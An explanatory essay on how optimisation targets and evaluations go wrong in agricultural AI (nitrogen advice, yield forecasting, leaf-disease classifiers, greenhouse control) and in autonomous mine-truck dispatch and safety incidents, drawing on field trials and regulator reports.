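A model can predict yields accurately and still give a farmer bad advice about fertiliser. A crop insurer needs to know how much grain a field produced, but a farmer deciding how much fertiliser to buy needs to know how much more grain another kilogram would produce, and whether that grain would be worth more than the fertiliser.

Suppose a maize field yields

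yield = 4 + 0.08N − 0.0002N²

tonnes per hectare, where N is kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. One more kilogram adds 0.08 − 0.0004N tonnes, which falls to zero at N = 200, so yield peaks there at 12 tonnes. If nitrogen costs $1.20 a kilogram and grain sells for $200 a tonne, the farmer should stop earlier, when another kilogram adds only 0.006 tonnes, or $1.20 worth of grain. That happens at N = 185. The last 15 kg cost $18 and earn $9. Software that maximises yield would make this mistake even with perfect forecasts, so it is a specification failure, though a small one.

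Neither target counts the nitrogen that washes into rivers and groundwater. In *Corn nitrogen rate recommendation tools' performance*, Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues (2020) put the cost of preventing this pollution at $2.75 per kilogram of nitrogen. If half of each extra kilogram escaped from the example field, the best rate for society would be about 168 kg. Cutting back to that rate would cost the farmer about $12 per hectare. If a farmer runs the software, the pollution creates a conflict of interest between her and the people downstream. If a public advisory service runs it and also aims to keep water clean, leaving pollution out of the target would be a specification failure.

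### Fertiliser advice in field trials

Ransom and colleagues ran the same maize trial at 49 sites in eight Midwestern states between 2014 and 2016. At each site they applied eight nitrogen rates, from 0 to 315 kg per hectare, and used the measured yields to find the most profitable rate. They then calculated what a farmer would have earned by following each of 31 recommendation tools. Nobody farmed by the tools' advice, so these profits are calculations based on the yield responses measured in the field.

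The oldest approach, the yield goal, multiplies the harvest a farmer expects by a fixed amount of nitrogen per bushel. Ohio State University Extension recommends a different method today, having used yield goals from the 1970s until 2005. Its replacement, Maximum Return to Nitrogen (MRTN), pools past trials from a region and finds the rate with the highest profit at current prices. Maize-N, a third tool, simulates the crop and soil using local weather and soil tests. None of them uses machine learning. For nitrogen applied at planting, they compared as follows:

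| Source of the rate | Average error against the most profitable rate | Sites within 30 kg of that rate |
|---|---|---|
| General yield-goal formula | 58 kg too high | 14% |
| MRTN (36 sites) | 16 kg too high | 39% |
| Maize-N | 70 kg too low | 18% |
| The farm's usual rate | 24 kg too high | 31% |

The yield-goal formula also tended to recommend more nitrogen at sites that needed less. Some of its excess may come from the trial's design, since the researchers set the yield goals 10 to 30% above the average county yield. Nebraska's version of the formula, which accounts for prices and nitrate already in the soil, recommended slightly too little nitrogen on average.

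The better target did not clearly increase farmers' profits. Farmers using Maize-N would have earned $269 per hectare less than at the most profitable rate, while every other tool fell short by $50 to $154, with few statistically significant differences among them. Pollution costs differed more. They were up to $185 per hectare higher with the worst yield-goal tools than with the most profitable rate.

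Maize-N did badly because it recommended too little nitrogen, which is usually a more expensive mistake than recommending too much. On many fields yield levels off above a certain nitrogen rate, so an excess wastes only fertiliser, whereas a shortage reduces yield. Farmers who are unsure therefore have a sensible reason to add extra. *Using on farm precision experimentation data to analyse maximum return to nitrogen* reports that few farmers have adopted MRTN, partly because its rates seem low to them.

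Palmero, Davidson and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same trials in *Environmental and societal costs of maize production decrease by addressing the uncertainty*. At the 32 sites they could use, the yield-maximising rate averaged 198 kg and the profit-maximising rate 180 kg. *A new perspective when examining maize fertilizer nitrogen use efficiency, incrementally* reports an average gap of 14 kg across three other datasets, close to the 15 kg in the example above. But the 95% range for the yield-maximising rate at a single site was 97 kg wide on average. Choosing profit over yield is right, but not knowing how a particular field will respond can easily cause a larger error than choosing the wrong objective.

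The right nitrogen rate also changes over time. *Ideal Nitrogen Fertilizer Rates in Corn Belt Have Been Climbing for Decades* (Roepke, 2025) reports that the profit-maximising rate for Midwestern maize has risen by about 1.2% a year for three decades. A recommendation that was right ten years ago would now be about 11% too low.

*On-farm testing of a dynamic model-based corn nitrogen management tool* (Paccioretti, Balboa and colleagues, 2025) compared Adapt-N, a tool that simulates soil, crop and weather, with experienced growers' own judgement at nine locations in Nebraska. Adapt-N and the growers used similar amounts of nitrogen and got similar yields. The study evaluated the nitrogen rates against the rate that maximises yield, which is not the rate that earns farmers the most.

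Two single-field trials published by the University of Nebraska–Lincoln compared returns from Adapt-N's nitrogen rate with returns from the grower's. On one field, Adapt-N's rate was 10 lb an acre lower and returned $1,322 an acre, against $1,336 for the grower's rate. On the other, it was 41 lb higher and returned $1,598, against $1,604. Neither difference in returns was statistically significant. Science Societies reports a more favourable average gain of $30 an acre in 125 trials. That may be a fair average, but the comparison depends on how good the growers' usual rates were, and the Nebraska growers were experienced research partners.

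### Accurate yields, wrong advice

Machine learning can also lead to bad advice because the usual accuracy score measures errors in the height of the yield curve, while a recommendation depends on its slope, meaning how much yield each extra kilogram of nitrogen adds. If a model underestimates the example field's yield by exactly 1.5 tonnes at every nitrogen rate, it still recommends 185 kg. A model with much smaller errors can recommend the wrong rate if its curve bends in the wrong place. Similarly, when a lender chooses whom to phone, how much a call would reduce a borrower's risk of default matters more than the risk itself.

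Wang and Yang (2026) tested this offline in *Accurate prediction is not profitable advice*, using 892 yield curves from two long-running wheat experiments in England. They trained six models, ranging from simple averages to machine learning, and calculated how much profit each recommendation would have lost in years held out of training. A model's accuracy at predicting yield was almost unrelated to the quality of its advice, with a rank correlation of 0.09. With only six models, that correlation is weak evidence, but the shape of the curves explains why a model can predict yield accurately and still give poor advice.

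At normal prices, following any of the six models lost more profit than following RB209, the standard British guide. Over the full range of prices tested, following the best single model lost a median of 0.070 tonnes of grain per hectare, twice as much as following RB209, and the model recommended 25 kg too much nitrogen on average. The best nitrogen rates used as the benchmark are rough estimates, because Wang and Yang fitted each curve to yields at only three nitrogen rates. Removing one observation typically moved the best rate by 23 kg.

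RB209 did worse when prices changed. Between 2020 and 2023, the amount of grain needed to buy a kilogram of nitrogen rose from 4.1 kg to 10.7 kg, which lowered the most profitable nitrogen rate from 219 to 174 kg. RB209's standard advice stayed at 219 kg, and the models did better at crisis prices. Better yield forecasts could not have fixed this, because the standard advice does not respond to prices, which the farmer cared about.

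The most useful improvement came from adjusting the recommendations afterwards. Wang and Yang pulled each one towards the average for similar fields and limited the change where the models disagreed. This cut losses by 43% at the second site without retraining and by 24% at the first, although the first site's result was statistically fragile. Adding weather data made the advice worse.

Tanaka, Heuvelink and colleagues (2024), in *Can machine learning models provide accurate fertilizer recommendations?*, found that small modelling choices can also change the advice. They trained 1,020 models on data from a wheat trial on a Japanese farm, combining each of four algorithms with every possible subset of eight soil properties. Across the models, the standard deviation of the recommended rates was 13% to 31% of the mean, depending on the location. They could not identify the best model because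 nobody knows the true best rate for each spot in the field.

Models trained on ordinary farm records may also overestimate how much nitrogen raises yields if farmers give more of it to their best land, which would have produced more grain anyway. Trials that deliberately vary the nitrogen rate avoid this problem, but farmers have to risk poor yields on part of their land to run them.

### Good regions and good years

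A yield model can also get a high score by predicting something its users already know. Developers often report R², the share of the variation in yields that a model explains. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

Suppose crop yields average 2 tonnes per hectare in one district and 6 in another, and each district is half a tonne above its average in good years and half a tonne below in bad ones. A model that predicts 2 and 6 every year has an R² of 0.94, because most of the variation is between the districts. But its predictions are the same in good and bad years, so it could help a company decide where to build a grain store but not help a government decide whether to import grain next year.

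Developers usually test a model on a random fifth of the records, which hides this weakness because the model has already trained on other records from the same districts and years. They can test forecasting better by holding out whole years, and test use in a new place better by holding out whole regions. *Yield forecasting with machine learning and small data* (2021) describes a stricter version of the whole-year test, in which developers also choose the model's settings without using the test year.

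In *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan*, Asif, Asif and colleagues (2026) report that their best single model had an R² of 0.994 on a random split but −0.20 when they held out whole years. The drop came mainly from an error in the public data. A faulty merge had left nine copies of each record, so the 414 rows contained only 46 independent observations, and the random split put copies of test records in the training set. Changing the test would normally cause a smaller drop.

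The researchers then rebuilt the national data for 1990–2024 without the duplicates. A straight line through each crop's past yields had a typical error of 0.29 tonnes per hectare, compared with 0.84 to 1.06 tonnes for the models that didn't have the year as an input. In separate wheat data from 36 districts of Punjab, most of the variation was between districts, and each district's average plus a common trend predicted about as well as machine learning.

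Tests across countries show a similar gap. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) compared random testing within countries in sub-Saharan Africa with holding out one whole country at a time. R² was 0.22 to 0.38 higher under random testing, partly because yields in Nigeria and Rwanda were unlike those in the other countries. Models that use weather data can also fail on new years. In *An empirical, Bayesian approach to modelling the impact of weather* (2020), predictions for US maize had negative R² values for held-out years.

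These offline tests reveal prediction errors that a poor test had hidden, not a wrong target. The errors matter for any use that depends on accurate predictions in bad years, including satellite yield estimates used to decide insurance claims.

### Leaves photographed in a laboratory style

Image models can get high scores from an even less useful source. PlantVillage is a public collection of 54,305 leaf photographs in 38 classes, such as "potato with late blight" and "healthy potato". The photographers picked each leaf, laid it on a grey or black background and used a single camera. Many models trained on PlantVillage correctly classify more than 98% of test images.

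Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, reduced each photograph to eight background pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. A classifier trained on these pixels, which contain no information about disease, got 49.0% of test images right. Random guessing would get 2.6% if the 38 classes were equally common. They are not, so a fairer baseline would be somewhat higher, but still far below 49%. As a check, Noyan did the same with images of handwritten digits, and the classifier scored 11.7%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

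People probably photographed different classes in different sessions, with different light, so a model can learn to recognise the session instead of the disease. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. Noyan's experiment shows that a shortcut exists, but not how much any particular disease model uses it.

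Noyan also cites an earlier result by Mohanty and colleagues, whose model was 99% accurate on PlantVillage but 31% accurate on photographs from other online sources. Shortcuts could explain much of that drop, but so could unfamiliar cameras, cluttered scenes and diseases at different stages. When Mohanty and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy fell by less than 1%. The model could still have used a shortcut, because lighting affects the leaf as well as the background.

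This is still a problem. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (2026) proposes testing each model on the full image, the leaf alone and the background alone. The Punjab researchers' maize classifier, which only distinguishes healthy from diseased leaves, scored 99.87% on PlantVillage and identified 96.4% of 336 diseased leaves it had not seen before. The second result is encouraging but needs a matching test on healthy leaves, because a classifier that labelled every leaf diseased would have identified all 336.

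Asif and colleagues had also hoped to use leaf health to predict yields, but none of the photographs came with yield records. They instead built a "health score" from soil nutrients, which was 0.9921 for every maize record and 0.0007 for every wheat record. The score therefore identified only the crop, not its health, and did not improve the forecasts.

### Net profit in a greenhouse

Developers in the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge start with a target closer to the grower's aim. In this competition, run by Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands, teams use software to grow a real crop. HortiDaily's *Team AuTomatoes wins Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* describes the goal of the second edition as maximising net profit from six months of cherry tomatoes, by raising yield and quality while limiting resource use. Net profit counted for 50% of the points, AI strategy for 30% and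 sustainability for 20%.

The winning team, AuTomatoes, made a net profit of €6.86 per square metre, and the runner-up made €6.26. The other results were €3.59, €3.35, €3.19 and €3.10. Wageningen reported that all the AI teams outperformed the human reference, a compartment run by three commercial growers, which puts the growers at €3.10. The top two teams earned at least twice as much as the growers, but the weakest AI team earned only nine cents more per square metre. With only one human-run compartment to compare against, a gap that small could easily be luck.

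Wageningen also found that different climate strategies produced similar total harvests but differed in sustainability, so yield would have been a poor way to choose between them. The third edition, which used lettuce, is a clearer example. According to HortiDaily's *Focus on crop temperature brings victory to Koala in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*, the winning team made the highest net profit without any LED lighting, and also saved heat and carbon dioxide. A controller that maximised growth would not have counted the electricity savings as a benefit.

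Teams in that edition had to ask permission to change their software once the crop was growing. Greenhouse Grower's *Familiar Face Wins Latest Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* reports that the organisers subtracted a charge for this access from the teams' profit. The winner needed access once, to fix a small mistake.

VentureBeat's *Microsoft researchers beat Tencent and Intel in autonomous greenhouse competition* reports that AI also beat the human team on net profit in the first Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, which used cucumbers. Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025) names Team IDEAS as the most profitable grower of dwarf tomatoes in the latest round. Both results come from real crops, but they were grown in research greenhouses with sensors, controlled climates and careful accounts of every input. Most open fields have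 none of these, so a farmer would find it harder to make net profit the software's target.

### Does farm AI raise yields at the environment's expense?

Some researchers warn that AI could repeat the history of earlier farm technology, which raised yields but also polluted water, eroded soil and reduced biodiversity. If developers train a system to maximise yield, damage to the soil or a river does not affect its score, so training does not discourage that damage. When thousands of farmers choose their own fertiliser rates, some of their mistakes cancel out, but if they all use the same software, one badly calibrated model could lead to over-fertilising across a whole region. This warning is based on history and on how optimisation works, not on something a farm AI system has done.

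The field evidence supports part of this argument. Yield-goal formulas did recommend too much nitrogen and increase pollution, which shows that the mechanism is real. But these formulas are simple arithmetic that farmers were using decades before machine learning. Farmers also apply too much nitrogen without any software. In Precision Conservation Management's *Farmers Who Applied Less Nitrogen Made $65 More Per Acre in 2025*, 68% of the highly productive Illinois maize fields on record received more than 200 lb of nitrogen per acre. Fields that received less than 150 lb earned $65 an acre more than those that received over 225 lb. The programme notes that this was not a controlled trial, so the farmers who applied less may have been thriftier in other ways too.

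The evidence on newer tools is mixed. The closest match to the warning comes from a Nebraska field where Adapt-N applied 41 lb more nitrogen than the grower, but the yield did not rise significantly, and Adapt-N is a simulation. On the other field, it applied less than the grower. Wang and Yang's models recommended too much nitrogen in offline tests even though the researchers had set them to maximise profit, so the cause was prediction error. None of these trials tested what happens when one system advises a whole region.

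Changing the target from yield to profit would remove some of the pollution at no cost to farmers. Sciworthy, summarising a 2025 study by Bandura, Laboski and colleagues, reports that farmers who fertilise near the most profitable rate probably also limit the environmental damage. Researchers disagree more about cutting nitrogen further. Palmero and colleagues estimate that farmers in the US Corn Belt could use 12 to 16% less nitrogen than the yield-maximising rate and expect to lose about 0.5 to 1.4% of their yield, while society would gain $230 million to $530 million from cleaner air and water. The study that Roepke describes gives a less favourable estimate for larger cuts. According to its abstract, published by Iowa State University's CARD in *Hayes publishes in Nature Communications* (2025), moving from the economic to the environmental optimum could reduce US maize productivity by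 6% while only slightly reducing nitrogen losses.

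## What do driverless mine trucks and their dispatch software leave out?

A driverless mine truck carries out its instructions with nobody in the cab to question them, whereas a farmer can ignore bad advice about fertiliser. An autonomous haulage system is the software, sensors and radio network that assign, route and drive these trucks. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study for the American workplace-safety institute NIOSH, cites a count of 1,070 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in 2022, about two thirds of them in Australia. The number has grown quickly since, and by July 2026 a single Chinese supplier, CiDi, had a fleet of more than 1,700 vehicles (Nordqvist, 2026, *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines*).

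A mine's owners want a steady supply of ore at low cost, with no injuries and no wrecked trucks. No part of the system encodes all of these goals, so a bad outcome can come from the target the dispatch software maximises or from a lower-level rule that is missing a condition.

### From the dispatcher to the brakes

The top layer is the dispatch software, which chooses where each truck goes after it loads or tips. Only this layer has much room to optimise, because the software can compare several shovels or dumps and pick the one with the best score. Even here, many mines use simple rules. *Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-inspired Adaptive Direct Policy Guidance for Truck Dispatching* (Meng, Tian and Zhang, 2025) reports that the most common method mines use is to assign each truck to one fixed shovel and dump, and to give faster shovels more truck capacity.

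The truck's route comes from a virtual map of the mine, on which staff mark lanes and speed zones. The system reserves the stretch of road ahead for one truck at a time, and other driverless trucks wait. A controller uses satellite positioning to keep the truck in its lane, and brakes hard if the truck strays outside it. The controller minimises the distance between the truck and its planned line, but it can't choose a better line or decide that the speed limit is too high for the weather.

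Laser scanners and radar detect objects that are not on the map. Manned vehicles in the area transmit their positions and carry a screen that shows where the driverless trucks are about to go. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) studied a Western Australian mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify as BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine. The sensors there could not distinguish a tumbleweed from a vehicle, so a truck might brake suddenly for either, and staff then had to clear the truck to continue.

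If a truck loses its radio link, it stops. This rule is meant to be safe, but at Jimblebar the sudden braking often carried trucks out of their lanes.

In May 2019, a semi-automated dozer following a programmed path at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales reversed into an excavator. No collision-avoidance system was operating. The dozer kept moving toward its programmed coordinates, hitting the excavator several more times, until it lost traction and stopped after about 14 seconds. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

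People still do much of the work that connects these layers. Pascoe et al. (2023) list tasks such as building the virtual map, clearing detected objects and calling trucks in to load. A mistake in any of these tasks can look like a software fault.

### Tonnes moved and ore delivered

Suppose a mine has ten trucks. Each can move 800 tonnes an hour of waste rock from nearby or 400 tonnes an hour of ore from further away, and the processing plant needs 2,000 tonnes of ore an hour. With x trucks on ore, the fleet moves

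400x + 800(10 − x) = 8,000 − 400x

tonnes an hour. Each truck that goes for ore lowers the total by 400 tonnes, so a dispatcher that maximises tonnes sends none. It moves 8,000 tonnes an hour and the plant gets nothing. Feeding the plant takes five trucks, which leaves five for waste and a total of 6,000 tonnes. The better plan looks 25% worse on a tonnage report. Truck utilisation, the share of time that trucks spend working, is 100% under both plans, so it can't tell them apart.

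Giving ore a higher value doesn't solve the problem. If a tonne of ore counts w times as much as a tonne of waste, a truck scores 400w on ore and 800 on waste, so every truck still goes to the waste when w is below 2 and to the ore when w is above 2. Sending every truck to the ore delivers twice as much as the plant needs and leaves behind waste that the mine must eventually move to reach more ore. The dispatcher needs either a constraint, such as a minimum of 2,000 tonnes of ore an hour, or a score that stops rising once the plant has enough ore.

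Perfect forecasts of travel times and breakdowns would not fix this, so it is a specification failure by the diagnostic questions set out earlier. A mine would normally notice an idle plant within hours, so the extreme version is unlikely to last, but a stockpile can hide the mistake. With 16,000 tonnes of ore in reserve, the plant could run for an eight-hour shift while all ten trucks moved waste. The shift would record its highest possible tonnage with no loss of production, and the next shift would start with an empty stockpile. *Dynamic Dispatching for Large-Scale Heterogeneous Fleet via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that mines judge production by the shift and that long-term performance is hard to measure directly while trucks are being dispatched.

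### What real dispatchers and learned ones maximise

Dispatch software can optimise for more than tonnes. Meng and colleagues describe optimisation methods that weigh production against cost and emissions, within limits on loading and tipping capacity. Simpler rules send a truck wherever it will finish soonest or wherever the queue is shortest. According to *Challenges of Applying Deep Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Dispatching* (2020), the rationale for the shortest-queue rule is that shorter trips mean more trips and so more production, but that reasoning holds only if every trip is equally useful.

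Meng and colleagues trained a dispatcher by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error to earn a reward. Their simulator was based on a Chinese open-pit coal mine, with 71 trucks, five loading sites and five tipping sites. In the simplest version, the only reward was 0.1 points per tonne of total output, given at the end of a run. Such a late reward gives little information about which decisions earned it, so a second version added points for tonnes moved during the run. It also deducted 0.5 points per minute of waiting and smaller amounts for loading, traffic jams and travel.

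These additions make training easier, but they are also proxies and can conflict with the original one. The reward subtracts 5 points for ten minutes of waiting and adds the same number for 50 tonnes at the end of the run. Points for tonnes during the run grow logarithmically with the size of each increment, so two increments of 100 tonnes score about 1.7 times as much as one of 200. The reward has no separate term for where the material ends up, the quality of the ore or wear on the roads.

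The simulation results also show why waiting time would be a poor target on its own:

| Dispatch method | Tonnes moved | Total waiting time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned dispatcher | 11,059 | 888 |
| Shortest processing time | 9,018 | 578 |
| Shortest trip | 8,703 | 2,493 |
| Shortest queue | 8,690 | 840 |
| Random choice | 8,219 | 834 |

The method with the least waiting moved 18% fewer tonnes than the learned dispatcher. Even random choice produced less waiting than the learned dispatcher. With small fleets, however, the learned dispatcher did worse than the simple rules, and none of these tests involved real trucks.

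Evidence of harm in working mines is much weaker than the theory. Companies announce their successes in tonnes. For example, The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that 78 converted trucks at Australia's Roy Hill mine have moved more than 500 million tonnes. But the dispatch software does not necessarily maximise the tonnage a company announces, and Roy Hill may well have strict requirements for feeding its plant.

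Among 432 driverless-truck incidents, Pascoe and colleagues recorded one in which a truck tipped ore onto a waste dump and another in which a truck tipped the wrong material onto a stockpile. A tonnage total would count both loads in full, but the records contain no evidence that a tonnage target caused either incident.

Some staff whom Haight and Burgess-Limerick interviewed described side effects of keeping machines busy. Surface haulage ran so steadily that excavator operators had to load constantly. At underground mines, people supervising loaders remotely could not feel the road's condition and might let the machines travel fast enough to need more maintenance. Both accounts are plausible, but neither includes measurements. Haight and Burgess-Limerick also credit automation with reducing wear by keeping equipment within its operating limits.

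### Driving in the same tracks

A controller that follows its lane very precisely may damage the road. Human drivers vary their position a little from trip to trip, which spreads the weight of the trucks across the surface. If a fleet makes 300 trips a day along exactly the same line, each wheel track takes 300 passes a day. The software could reduce that to about 100 by dividing the trips evenly among three lines far enough apart that the tracks don't overlap.

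The field evidence for this effect comes from one water-cart operator, who told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that roads had become rougher when autonomous haulage arrived. The operator suggested varying the wheels' position to avoid "tram tracks", especially at intersections. Heavier traffic or a change in road maintenance could also explain the rougher roads. To separate these causes, a mine could vary the trucks' paths on one road, keep them fixed on a similar road with the same traffic, and measure the ruts on both.

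If the effect is real, it is a small specification failure. The controller minimises the truck's distance from the planned line, and more accurate steering would make the ruts worse, but the mine's operator wants cheap, safe haulage, which depends on a road in good condition.

### Rain at Jimblebar

On 16 March 2019, during a fast-moving storm at BHP's Jimblebar mine, an empty driverless truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* quotes the state's director of mine safety, who said the empty truck was travelling at about 14 km/h at impact and the loaded truck at 27 km/h. Nobody was hurt. BHP confirmed to the regulator that it had not applied its speed restriction procedures to the driverless fleet because the weather had changed so suddenly. The regulator issued an improvement notice requiring adequate controls while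 it investigated.

A speed limit stands in for the ability to stop in time. Once the brakes are on, a truck on level ground needs a distance of roughly

d = v² / (2μg)

to stop, where v is its speed, μ is the grip between tyre and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If rain cuts the grip to a third, the distance triples. A truck that normally travels at 40 km/h would have to slow to 40/√3, or about 23 km/h, to stop in the same distance as on a dry road.

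Human drivers at Jimblebar could see the rain, slow down and warn one another. Pascoe and colleagues found that the driverless trucks could not detect a wet road in advance, so they depended on traction control and on staff to add speed zones to the map. Those staff can be very busy. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a controller who described looking after 25 trucks on average, where previously 40 drivers could have thought for themselves.

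Even the speed zones could cause slides. In the early years of the system, a truck travelling at 60 km/h would brake hard as soon as it reached a 20 km/h zone. This slowed it to the new limit but could carry it out of its lane, particularly on a wet road.

A slide in July 2017 at an open pit in Western Australia is a clearer case of a rule that may have defeated its purpose. An empty truck was descending a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost grip. It slowed to 9 km/h while staying in its lane, then left its planned path, which triggered emergency braking. The truck slid into the bank of earth beside the road. The initial investigation found that someone had overwatered the ramp, and engineers concluded from the truck's data that it had "operated as designed". Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, point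 out that emergency braking may not be the best response to a slide. If so, the braking rule was a specification failure, because it was meant to keep the truck under control.

The March 2019 collision fits the same definition more loosely. The trucks' instructions did not cover the condition of the road, and the procedure for correcting that omission was too slow. But neither truck was maximising something at the expense of safety. This assessment would change if staff had delayed the speed restriction to protect production, but the director's statement contains no sign of that.

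Slides have continued elsewhere. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026) lists two in the last week of February. One loaded autonomous truck came to rest in the oncoming lane, and another spun 90 degrees. The summary does not give the causes.

It is unclear whether driverless trucks slide more often than manned ones. Pascoe and colleagues linked 116 driverless-truck incidents and 32 manned-truck incidents to road conditions. The driverless rate per hour driven was about four times as high. Differences in reporting could explain part of that gap, because a driver may not report a small skid that an automated system would log as leaving its lane.

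### An intersection that existed only in software

The best-documented collision with a manned vehicle happened at Jimblebar in August 2014. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes how, during a night shift, a control-room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The intersection and the loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked them on the ground or told other workers about them. The driver of an oncoming water cart tried to swerve on realising where the truck was going, but the vehicles collided. The driver had minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

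The truck detected the water cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The regulator blamed poor procedures for planning new roads and releasing them in the control system. The water cart had a screen for following the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of what the truck was about to do. The main causes were a procedure and an interface, and a different dispatch objective would not have helped, because the truck would have taken the same unmarked turn to collect any load from that excavator.

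In the regulator's public summaries of incidents involving autonomous trucks, the most common kind is a manned vehicle entering the path reserved for a truck. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 summaries between January 2010 and May 2021. Eighteen were of this kind, and seven of those ended in a collision. Ten were slides. In several near misses, the driver had misread the screen or was looking at it instead of the road.

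The safety system can also change how people drive. In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 metres from a turning autonomous truck, which had braked to avoid it. The driver did not stop or report the incident. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver trusted the truck to give way. They warn that the same behaviour on a slippery road could kill someone. Their interpretation is based on a short summary, and the driver may have misjudged the distance instead.

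### When the signal comes back

Stopping when communications fail is a sensible rule, but someone also has to decide when a truck may move again. On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck reversed into a parked one at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine. According to a newspaper report quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, the truck stopped when it lost its wi-fi connection, detected the parked truck when the connection returned, stayed still for a time and then reversed into it.

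Fortescue's chief executive said the Christmas Creek collision was "not the result of any failure of the autonomous system", as Burton (2019) reports in *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*. Haight and Burgess-Limerick disagree, and infer an error in communications between the truck and the control room. The two views would be compatible if a person had cleared the obstacle remotely. At Jimblebar, trucks did back over banks of earth after staff overrode a detection. But the regulator's one-sentence public summary of the Christmas Creek collision doesn't explain why the truck moved, so the cause remains uncertain.

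A near miss in December 2019 is much better documented. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from Western Australia's mines regulator, DMIRS, describes how two autonomous trucks stopped after a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed. Two operators went to drive the trucks away manually. Everyone assumed that the trucks had lost their connection, but they had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the system was keeping the trucks out of a safety zone around those vehicles.

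The trucks were in "exception mode", in which a truck waits for a problem to clear and then continues with its last command. Staff deactivated the disconnected vehicles one by one. When they deactivated the last one, the safety zone disappeared, and both trucks sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator was boarding and managed to take control, while the other got out of the way.

The regulator listed unclear procedures, modes that the operators misunderstood, status lights they had not noticed, and the trucks' inability to detect a person about to board. Problems with procedure and interface explain most of this incident. The restart rule also had a gap, because it let the trucks move once the recorded problem ended, even if someone was standing beside them.

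A similar gap appeared at BHP Mitsubishi Alliance's Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, probably in August 2023. *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reports that communications failed while a driverless truck was in position for loading. The excavator's operator lowered the bucket and left the cab. Communications returned as the operator was climbing back in, and the truck reversed into the excavator. No one was injured. The state's chief inspector of coal mines found no defect in the equipment, while a union safety representative called the incident a failure of safety systems. The Queensland inspectorate told mines to review how they restart after a loss of communications.

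At Goonyella and in the 2019 near miss, people had moved while the trucks were stopped. Restoring the signal does not show where those people are. Requiring a fresh check of the area before each restart would lose some production, but it would address the danger directly. DMIRS recommended more reliable networks and safe states that people can clearly recognise before approaching a truck.

Boarding a truck in the wrong operating state is still dangerous. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025), covering late December, includes an incident in which a worker boarded an autonomous truck to lubricate it without the required protection. In the same week, a conventional haul truck slid into another, and one operator needed an assessment for back injuries.

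### Did the system fail?

An autonomous system can work as designed and still have a bad design. Companies often respond to these incidents by saying that the system worked, which is often true in a narrow sense. Trade coverage of the March 2019 collision, such as Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar*, also pointed to the road conditions rather than a fault in the control system.

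Whether the system is at fault depends on what counts as part of it, as in the dispute over Malawi's drought insurance. A mine runs its trucks together with the map, the speed zones and the restart procedure. If staff must notice every storm and enter it by hand, a slow response is a weakness of the whole arrangement, even when the software on the truck is faultless. A narrower definition that covers only the truck and its software is still useful to engineers, who need to know whether to repair a sensor or rewrite a procedure.

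No official account of these incidents attributes a collision to a dispatcher maximising tonnage. Production pressure could still have affected how quickly staff restarted trucks or how rarely they slowed them, but incident summaries of a few sentences would probably omit this. Internal production targets, messages between controllers and records of when they changed speed limits would be better evidence.

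Some recent accidents have no public explanation. At BHP's Escondida copper mine in Chile, a union reported that a driverless truck had hit a shovel on 25 August 2025 and that another had overturned the week before. According to Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, BHP replied that one of the incidents had happened in March and that it was still investigating the collision with the shovel. The company said no people had been exposed, but the union's leader pointed out that staff still maintain roads in the area. The union has often criticised BHP during contract negotiations, and BHP had announced only a month earlier that the rollout was complete, so both had reasons to present the accidents in ways that suited them.

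### How much safer are driverless trucks?

Haulage with drivers is also dangerous. The best-known comparison of the two comes from the Jimblebar mine, where Pascoe and colleagues analysed 998 truck incidents from the financial years 2014 to 2018, while the mine was replacing drivers. The incident rate fell 91%, from 589 per million driving hours in the first year to 51 in the last.

Almost all of that drop came in the final year. The rate rose to 858 in 2015 and was still 540 in 2017. Mining Technology reports that Jimblebar became BHP's first fully autonomous site in November 2017, so removing the last drivers may have made a large difference. However, the difference between the two fleets over the whole period was much smaller than that drop, with 866 incidents per million hours for driverless trucks and 968 for manned ones.

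The published figures also contradict each other. The study's average for the whole period, 921 incidents per million hours, is higher than the rate in any of the five years. Either the annual and overall rates use different incidents or hours, or one set is wrong. Until someone explains the difference, the 91% is weak evidence for the size of the improvement.

The injury counts are more convincing. Drivers were hurt in 136 of the 566 manned-truck incidents, while only 3 of the 432 driverless-truck incidents injured a technician. The study's rates imply that the two fleets drove roughly similar hours, and even a large error in that estimate would leave a big difference. Most of the drivers' injuries came from jolts, rough roads and long hours in the seat, so taking the driver out of the cab prevents many injuries however well the software drives.

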